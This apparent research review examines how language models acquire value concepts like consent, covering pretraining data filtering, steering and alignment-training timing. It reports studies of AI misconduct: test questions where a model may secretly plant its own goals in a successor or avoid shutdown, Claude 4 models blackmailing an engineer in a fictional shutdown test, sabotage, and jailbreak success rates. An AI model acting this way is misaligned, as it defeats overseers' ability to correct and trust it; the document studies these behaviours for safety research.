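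The best evidence for convergence comes from comparing trained networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that more capable models represent the world more similarly, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. Researchers often measure this similarity by taking an item, such as a photograph and its caption, and comparing its nearest neighbours in each model. If three of the five nearest match, the overlap is 0.6. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

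Some of the apparent convergence is a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) compared similarity scores with those that arise by chance when the items are shuffled. As summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours after this correction, but the trend towards a similar overall layout largely disappeared. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026), the correction may itself have removed a real trend, so it remains unclear whether the overall layouts converge.

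*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612 on a measure of overall layout. Much of the similarity on that measure must therefore come from the models' common design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that matching patterns may be partly coincidental and do not show that two models represent the same thing.

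Even a natural concept may not take a usable form in a particular network, just as the map did not in most of Yang and Park's city models.

The hypothesis is also more plausible for what people care about than for how much weight they give each thing. A model needs some notion of pain, promises and threats to predict what people will do next. But it can predict an argument about whether a forced promise is binding without representing either answer as correct.

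### Concepts that convergence would miss

If models learn concepts that recur across their data, they are most likely to miss those that rarely appear. A distinction that matters mainly to hospice nurses or asylum lawyers may appear in too few documents to change many predictions. Even if a model learned the distinction, its representation might not be easy to read, as Lee and colleagues describe for company chief executives.

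Moral concepts from minority traditions are scarce in training data, and they also compete with more common concepts. Suppose in some community a patient's decision about surgery properly belongs to the whole family. A model trained on thousands of accounts of individual consent could mistake the family's involvement for pressure. Its concept of individual consent could then persist, like the legacy features in image networks, because it would be right in most of the cases the model encounters.

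Other concepts are missing because nobody has formulated them yet. Before the 1970s, English had no common term for sexual harassment, although many women could have described it. Text from before then does discuss unwelcome advances, employers' power and the fear of losing a job. Whether brief fine-tuning could teach the concept to a language model trained only on that text would depend on whether the model represented those things in a form it could combine.

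## What happens when value-related text is left out of pretraining

Developers often remove toxic or dangerous text before pretraining so that the model has less of it to imitate. Such a model is the closest AI equivalent of an animal reared in the dark, but the deprivation is rarely complete, because filters miss some text and language models can learn from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from short phrases in them. Most filtering experiments are therefore better evidence about concepts that are rare in the data than about concepts that are absent.

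### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a collection of web pages with most toxic text removed. To this training data they added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each proportion.

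The researchers then trained a probe on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless texts, using 8,960 examples that people had rated. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), so the model without 4chan text evidently had some concept of toxicity too. But the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

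Li and colleagues then steered 30 heads away from toxicity, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100. The table shows these scores for one set of prompts and the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages a model's general ability.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
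| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, however, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss rose by 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Strong steering almost eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity but did more general damage to it than to the clean model, so the practical advantage of the 4chan model is that it needs only weak steering.

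The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text. With more, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues expect the best proportion to differ for other models and datasets, and two models per level are too few to locate it precisely.

The pattern was similar after fine-tuning. With preference optimisation, the toxicity score was 38.9 for the clean model, 27.5 with 10% 4chan text, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. The added text reduced the score much less with supervised fine-tuning (39.3 for the clean model, 37.6 with 10%). The researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from strongly steered models, and succeeded on 46% of prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan one. They used only 200 prompts, so this difference could be chance.

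### Why a rare concept is hard to adjust alone

Li and colleagues explain the result by superposition. A network usually has to represent more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the directions for those features cannot all be at right angles to one another. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|

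Here v<sub>i</sub> is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature.

A result called the Welch bound limits how low entanglement can go. If N directions share M dimensions, the squared overlaps between one direction and all the others add up to at least N/M − 1 on average. The researchers' toy transformer had 12 features in 4 dimensions, so the sum is at least 12/4 − 1 = 2. Dividing this among the other 11 features gives 0.18 each, and the square root of that is about 0.43. In general form:

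√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

If the overlaps are uneven, the largest must be bigger than this.

A set of 12 vectors comes close to the limit. It contains every vector with two entries of equal size and two zeros, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), with opposite vectors counted once. Each is at right angles to three others and has an overlap of 0.5 with the remaining eight, so every feature has an entanglement of 0.5.

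The trained toy models did much worse, with entanglement of around 0.8 for ordinary features. Their 12 features were short repeating sequences from three generators, and the experimenters made one generator's sequences rarer. These rare sequences were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the experimenters added more examples of them.

This is likely because training corrects an overlap only to the extent that it causes errors. Overlap between two common features causes frequent errors, but overlap involving a rare feature causes few, so training does little to move the rare feature away from its neighbours.

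Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the activations 5 units away from toxicity then also moves them 4 units away from informality, so the model becomes more formal as well as less toxic. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect would be only half a unit. An experimenter could try to push along only the part of the toxicity direction that informality does not share. But in the toy model, eleven other features share four dimensions, so every part of the toxicity direction generally overlaps with at least one of them.

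Real models have far more room for features. However many features there are, the Welch limit never exceeds 1/√M, which is about 0.03 for the 1,024-number vectors in these OLMo models. Toxicity therefore does not have to share a direction with a common feature for lack of space, although training may still cause them to share one. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in the OLMo models. The smaller side effects of weak steering support their explanation, but only indirectly.

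### How much text restores an omitted subject

If a model missed a subject in pretraining, developers might teach it that subject later. The best measurements of how hard this is come from researchers who hope it is hard, because they want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download and retrain.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but scored no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models still did not fully recover the knowledge. Methods that suppress knowledge after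 pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not a large amount in absolute terms. The slow relearning in this experiment does not show that the knowledge was out of reach.

In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the omitted subject was medicine, and models recovered it much sooner. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of the pretraining text most related to medicine. For some models, they also added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the removed text harder to predict. They then measured how many tokens of medical research papers each model needed to train on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

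| Parameters (millions) | Tokens needed after filtering alone (millions) | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 2.09 |

When value-related text was filtered out of pretraining, the smallest model needed about three times as many tokens to learn the value concepts later, and the largest needed about twenty times as many. But every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining.

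The two studies thus differ by a factor of thousands in how much further training filtering alone withstands. Their models and filters were different, but the choice of test probably matters more. A hundred thousand tokens is perhaps twenty research papers. These cannot cover much of medicine, but they can teach a model the vocabulary and style of such papers, which alone makes the next paper easier to predict. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, which a model can answer only if it has learned those facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results also suggest that the test matters. Their largest suppressed model was still worse on medical exam questions than the model with filtering alone, long after it had caught up at predicting medical papers.

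### Missing facts and missing concepts

Neither study removed the kind of concept that values depend on. O'Brien and colleagues removed mainly specialised facts and left most general biology in place. Their filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a passage containing the answer, so they had the concepts needed to use the facts they were missing.

Rathi and Radford filtered a broader category, medical content, out of the pretraining data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in some cases deleting individual medical words and phrases from otherwise harmless pages. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When asked common health questions, it sometimes put things in the wrong category. One filtered model, for example, called bone cysts a type of bacteria.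 A passage with the right answer would probably help such a model less, because the model would have to interpret it using the same confused categories.

A model can look up a missing fact about consent, such as the age at which a patient can consent to surgery in Portugal. But if it does not distinguish agreement from submission, it would have no basis for choosing what to look for. It could process a complete case file, including the surgeon's threats, and still treat the patient's yes as consent.

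Facts and concepts also differ in how much text a model needs to learn them later. A model has to learn facts more or less one by one, so a large body of them needs a lot of text. A single distinction might need only a few well-chosen examples, or far more text if a feature the model learned earlier already gets most cases right. The token counts from biology and medicine therefore can't be used to estimate how much text a moral concept would need.

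Moral concepts are much harder to leave out of pretraining data than facts about a particular virus. Those facts appear in few documents, but pressure and reluctance come up in so many that removing every mention would leave a corpus of little use for training.

### The case for filtering and the case against

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes evidence that harmful pretraining data can make a system either safer or less safe. The strongest evidence for filtering out such data concerns what models know, while the strongest evidence against it concerns how they behave. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models lost little beyond the filtered subject and were slow to relearn it.

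*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on different text. After safety training and then harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on text with the best safety rating complied with 43.8%. The researchers think the second model complied more often because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them.

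The researchers then put the harmful material back in altered form. Adding unsafe pages rewritten to explain their dangers reduced compliance to 33.6%. Dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request reduced it to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%. This is good evidence for teaching models about harm, but it does not show that they need to read the original harmful text. The safest-only model's data was also less varied, which may account for part of the five-point rise.

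*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, before any post-training, a model pretrained entirely on safe text was the least safe of the four compared. The other three had all been trained on rewritten pages and refusals, so this comparison also favours explaining unsafe material over leaving it out, but it doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the added text.

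O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not against propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to help with harmful requests, because a model needs no special knowledge to have them. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, fits this view. The strictest available filter reduced the rate of unsafe pictures only from 16.6% to 13.6%, and later fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the rate in every model.

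### Tests of whether filtered models recognise what they missed

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can recognise a subject that its training data left out. Linear probes separated medical from other words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while answering everyday requests. The model pretrained on data with individual medical words removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more everyday requests. The model pretrained on data with whole medical documents removed refused everyday requests nearly as often as health questions.

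This seems to contradict the evidence from toxicity, but Rathi and Radford offer a plausible explanation. A model trained on almost no medical text can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. That does not work for toxicity, because toxic sentences consist mostly of ordinary words that also appear many times in the harmless text the model was trained on.

Unfamiliarity is a crude signal, however. The filtered models could recognize medical text, but they struggled when Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The refusal test did not require the models to distinguish between medical topics, because its everyday requests contained no medical questions.

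Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied the line between hazardous biology and ordinary virology. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous questions, but to answer the same questions when a special marker came first. Users never receive the marker, so the model refuses in normal use. It wrongly refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 for a model trained only to refuse. But it also answered 17.9% of hazardous questions correctly, compared with 1.9% for the other model.

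To test whether knowledge was responsible, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the marked examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions (correlation 0.54). The relationship is loose, but it is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves. All the models had gone through normal pretraining, so the experiment shows that knowing the subject helps during fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if its pretraining data had been filtered from the start.

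Together, these experiments suggest that a filtered model can learn to avoid a whole subject but has trouble making fine distinctions within it. Avoiding the subject may be enough to prevent misuse, but it is a poor substitute for understanding consent, where harmful and harmless cases involve the same people, places and words.

### What filters leave behind

A model may still learn what harmful text would have taught it after that text is removed from pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it. With those statements filtered out, small models still learned from the remaining text that particular drugs had dangerous side effects, and they could use this knowledge to name a drug that causes a given effect.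 When the researchers bypassed the models' refusals, 30.6% of attempts produced a harmful answer. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought that figure close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Keeping the side effects and adding regular safety labels to the pretraining text worked better, with 7.6% harmful answers and 75.0% accuracy. The researchers also tried the labels on real web text with 1.7-billion-parameter models. A model that saw them in both pretraining and post-training caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, while one that saw them only in post-training still caught 80.4% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The difference narrowed as model size increased to four billion parameters, the largest they trained.

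Filtering also requires a decision about what counts as harmful, and people disagree about that. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters for pretraining data, includes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the filters kept, although one annotator thought it might encourage drug use. Annotators worried that removing other sentences would leave a model without practical health information or some political points of view.

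The most useful texts for learning a concept like consent may be among those a filter is most likely to remove. Accounts of abuse and coercion are distressing and often explicit, but they also describe people who said yes and did not mean it. If a filter removed these accounts and kept cheerful stories of agreement, the word "consent" would still be common in the data, but many of the cases that show why a spoken "yes" is not enough would be missing.

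## Teaching values late in training: experiments on timing

If a window for learning values closes during pretraining, a model that reads the relevant text late should end up worse than one that reads it from the start. In 2023, Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared early and late teaching in models of about 100 million parameters. According to Sam and colleagues' summary, models that learned from human preferences during pretraining wrote less toxic text than those that did so during fine-tuning. Newer experiments with larger models do not show such a clear advantage for early teaching.

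### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from film plots to technical papers on AI risk. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that a model asked to act as an AI assistant would draw on these descriptions. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, then midtrained each on 50 billion tokens.

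One model was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on the same text without the roughly 9% of documents that a blocklist had flagged for discussing AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The synthetic documents were news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and plot summaries.

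The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The bad answer always has a practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Small models often favour whichever answer comes first, so Tice and colleagues averaged the results over both answer orders and four wordings. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer before any post-training.

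| Text in pretraining and midtraining | Questions the documents covered | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers generated the documents from the questions in the first column, with about 2,800 documents of each type per question, so the drop from 45% to 9% could partly reflect training on material based on those same questions. They generated none from the 1,503 textbook questions, so the drop from 40% to 6% on those is better evidence, although the two sets of questions have the same format and cover similar risks.

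The test mostly measures which answer a model favours, rather than whether it understands the difference, because the same understanding can produce a high or low score depending on the prompt. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad answer less than 1% of the time. When they asked it what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked the bad answer 99% of the time.

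All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The rate of bad answers fell to 35% in the model trained on ordinary text but rose from 9% to 13% in the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly dealt with users' harmful requests rather than an AI's own ambitions.

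### The same lesson in the last 1%

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained additional models, including the documents about well-behaved AI either only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Half of those extra tokens came from the documents, and half came from text repeated from midtraining.

| When the documents appeared | Bad answers before post-training | Bad answers after post-training |
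|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only (last 9%) | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Final stage only (last 1%) | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Teaching values at the latest point tested had the largest effect at first, but most of that advantage disappeared during post-training. The final result was still within two percentage points of teaching values throughout training, and it took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

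That gap is too small to support a claim about timing. If a learning window were closing, the model trained on the documents in the final stage should have done worst, but the one trained on them in midtraining did. This might be because the documents made up half of the final stage and only about 1% of midtraining. It might also be chance, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind, as each took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Their margins of error cover differences between prompts but not between training runs.

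The learning rate also matters. In the final stage it rose again to three-quarters of its pretraining peak, and Pawlak's image networks recovered much better from early deficits after a similar reset. The result may not hold when late teaching uses the much lower rates common in fine-tuning.

Training on text about badly behaved AI in the final stage also had an effect that lasted through post-training. Models trained this way then gave bad answers 46% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary text and 27% for the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure made bad conduct easier for post-training to target, as in the experiments with toxic text.

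### Models that had read little about AI

Throughout pretraining, the late-taught models in this comparison were trained on text that discussed AI. An appendix to *Alignment Pretraining* contains a stricter test, in which the models were trained on text without that discussion before the synthetic documents were introduced. The next table compares both kinds of model after post-training. Each row uses a different system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question.

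| System prompt | Ordinary text, taught throughout | Ordinary text, taught in last 1% | AI text removed, taught throughout | AI text removed, taught in last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| "You are an AI assistant" | 12.4% | 14.4% | 10.6% | 14.5% |
| The same, with "helpful" | 14.1% | 14.3% | 10.8% | 15.1% |
| The same, with "helpful, honest, and harmless" | 9.3% | 9.4% | 7.3% | 12.4% |

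Without a system prompt, the filtered model did better when the lesson came late, but with any of the three prompts it did four or five points better when the lesson ran throughout. The pattern was the same on the textbook questions.

Filtered models that never saw the documents gave bad answers 28% to 33% of the time. Even under the least favourable prompt, teaching late achieved three-quarters of the improvement that teaching throughout training achieved. These figures show no sign that the late teaching came too late for the models to learn. Under the three prompts, however, late teaching fell further behind in filtered models than in ordinary ones, as one would expect if earlier familiarity with a subject helps later learning. The evidence for this is weak because there was only one run of each model.

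The filter was aimed at text about AI, not at concepts about human values. Its blocklist looked for names such as HAL 9000, technical terms, and negative descriptions of robots or other intelligent machines. A filtered model could still read about employees who deceive their managers and officials who refuse to give up power. Late training then applied familiar ideas about honesty and loyalty to AI, an unfamiliar kind of agent. By contrast, a model that had never learned the concept of pressure would have more to learn about consent.

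### Safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues varied the timing within pretraining. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The models saw only safe text until they switched to a mixture that included explanations of harmful material and examples of refusals. The switch came at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%.

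The best time to switch depended on how the finished model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, both right after pretraining and after instruction training. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, switching at about 20% worked best.

Starting early worked better with a method called SafeBeam. During pretraining, the researchers had scattered a special marker through harmful passages. SafeBeam generates ten continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, according to the model's predictions. This requires a close association between the marker and harmful content, and models that started early had more time to learn it. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text most clearly in these models.

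Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it. Those that switched 60% of the way through training had 240 billion tokens left, compared with 600 billion for those that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently give better results, so quantity alone cannot explain them. They suggest that a model may learn about safety more robustly once it has a general grasp of language, but they did not test this.

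The models that switched at 60% had already trained on 360 billion tokens of text selected to be safe, yet they often behaved as well as the models that started early, or better. The long delay evidently did not prevent them from learning. But the 240 billion tokens that remained after the switch are far more than any developer uses for fine-tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about training that is both late and short.

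### Reversion to pretraining behaviour

Values taught late in training also have to persist through any training that follows. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat training as data compression. In their theory, pretraining data influence the model much more than alignment data because there are far more of them.

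In one experiment, researchers saved successive checkpoints of each model and collected answers from each checkpoint. For every model and dataset they tried, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers. They conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one, which they call resistance. Some of the difference might arise because the later checkpoint has had more practice with answers of that kind.

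Ji and colleagues also describe a rebound, in which fine-tuning against the earlier alignment quickly returns a model to its pretraining behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models trained on more aligned examples started out better in these experiments but deteriorated faster. It also argues that some fine-tuning examples cause more reversion than others, chiefly those whose target answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions.

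Tice and colleagues found no reversion when they trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rate of bad answers stayed close to its level after post-training. This does not contradict the rebound, because training on Python code neither rewards nor punishes a model for deceiving its developers. Together, the two results suggest that unrelated training is less of a danger to values taught late than training that opposes them.

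A model can also fall back on pretraining without forgetting anything, if its later training never covered the situation it faces. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this explains why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test where they faced being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training used conversations, whereas the test let them act on their own with tools. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which may mean that its safety training was tied to the Claude character.

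### Teaching a written specification before fine-tuning

Anthropic's remedy was to teach the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AI characters. They then trained it on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

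Models recalled the constitution more accurately when trained on documents than when trained on the same content as questions and answers. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models usually acquire knowledge from documents, while training on conversations mainly teaches them how to use it.

Explanations also helped in fine-tuning. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations much like the tests lowered the rate of bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which users rather than the AI faced the dilemma and asked for advice, achieved the same improvement. This is some of the best evidence that what an AI learns late in training can carry over to unfamiliar situations.

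OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave it reasoning training in mathematics and code but no safety training. On the original two-answer questions, documents about good conduct still helped and documents about bad conduct still hurt, but both effects were smaller than before.

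On most tests of conversation, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and a model that had read either set behaved at least as well as one that had read neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct of any kind, whatever example the documents set, may make the issue more salient to a model, which then learns good conduct more efficiently from reinforcement learning.

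In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models made-up rules, which therefore could not have appeared in pretraining. The models assigned crews to trading voyages. A fictional charter gave priority to qualified crews that had received the least work, and did not mention price. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed the charter. Another copy read about dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew.

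Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew, so the examples didn't show which of the two to follow. When the charter and the price later favoured different crews, each copy's choices depended on the documents it had trained on earlier. The first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

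The effect was easy to overturn. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following in the first copy fell from 90% to 13%, and preference for the cheapest crew in the second fell from 92% to 46%. Those 164 were the only examples that distinguished between the two motives, so they had much the same effect as contrasting cases do in gradient starvation. But in conversation, the first copy still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

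The documents also helped only partly with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter and 19% after training on unrelated text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples.

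The post-training method also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following about four times as much after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning without visible reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition and one simple game, but they fit the other two studies fairly well. Anthropic's later training taught the same values as its documents, and the gains lasted, while OpenAI's reasoning training did not address values, and the gains mostly faded outside the original test. Documents late in training seem to work best as preparation for fine-tuning that teaches the same values.

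### How quickly expressed values change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training to see when their answers to political and moral questions changed. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly made it more neutral but made it support immigration more often.

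Preference optimisation usually changed the models' values less. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers tend to express the same values, so they provide little signal for changing a model's values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed in the values they expressed, preference optimisation did change the models' answers. Their conclusion that the standard data do little is slightly too strong, because one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 with those data.

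Such fast changes would be surprising if the models had to learn new concepts. A pretrained model has already been trained on arguments from every side of the immigration debate, and fine-tuning mainly changes which side it expresses. The study therefore shows that late training readily changes expressed values, but not how well it can teach a distinction the model didn't learn in pretraining.

### Whether to teach early or late

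The best argument for early teaching is that later training builds on it. Tice and colleagues think a model that enters post-training with good dispositions may be less likely to learn a bad goal during that stage and then hide the goal to protect it. Sam and colleagues found that early lessons also gave their models a clearer internal separation between safe and harmful text. And with early teaching, a developer doesn't have to notice what a model is missing in time to teach it.

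However, early teaching does not guarantee that a model will keep behaving well after further training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, reckless investment tips or dangerous sports recommendations, all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining was not consistently more resistant than the others.

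Late teaching is much easier to test and correct than early teaching. A developer can try several versions of a final stage on one pretrained model, and can add a concept nobody had thought of when pretraining began. Lessons taught late through reinforcement learning may also generalize widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

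For dispositions that depend on concepts the model already has, the evidence favours late teaching as a practical default, with early teaching as a useful addition. A missing concept is a harder case, and a developer would first need to find out whether the model lacks it.

### One late lesson from start to finish

Suppose a developer suspects that a pretrained model does not distinguish willing agreement from agreement under pressure. No published experiment has taught a model this distinction late in training, but other work provides some support for most of the steps involved.

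The first step is to test the model before changing it. The developer writes pairs of cases that differ only in whether a person could have refused without penalty. The pairs cover several kinds of pressure, such as threats, debts, dependence on a carer and fear of losing a job. The developer trains a probe on all but one kind, then tests it on the one left out. Reblitz-Richardson used the same design for other moral distinctions. A word-only classifier and a control task with random labels would be the baselines.

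A second check is to put a short definition of consent in the prompt. If the model then judges new cases well, it already has the necessary parts and needs little added information, in the sense Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure. If it still fails, it may lack the concept or be poor at following definitions.

| What the tests find | Likely state of the concept | Method to try first | Evidence for the method |
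|---|---|---|---|
| The probe works on the new kind of pressure, but the model's answers ignore pressure | Present but outweighed | Fine-tuning on contrasting cases | Good in image networks, indirect in language models |
| The probe works only moderately, and a little noise defeats it | Faint | Continued pretraining on documents, then fine-tuning | Good for AI conduct, partial for invented rules |
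| The probe works on familiar kinds of pressure and fails on the new one | Missing, or split between subjects | Longer continued pretraining, or representation distillation if a better model exists | Small models and artificial tasks |

No experiment has established where to draw the line between faint and missing concepts, so the table is only a guide to what to try first, in order of cost.

The developer might then write 800 cases in which someone agrees to an operation, with 100 for each combination of three facts: whether she says yes aloud or only nods, whether she signs a form, and whether she is free to refuse. Only the last fact decides the label. A model that relies only on the spoken "yes" or only on the signature gets 400 right. The developer also needs cases in which someone is free to refuse and does so, or the model could learn that being free to refuse is enough for consent.

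The answers should explain why pressure matters, because explanations helped a lot in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that if the developer uses preference optimisation, the better and worse answers in each pair should be equally fluent and differ in how they treat the pressure.

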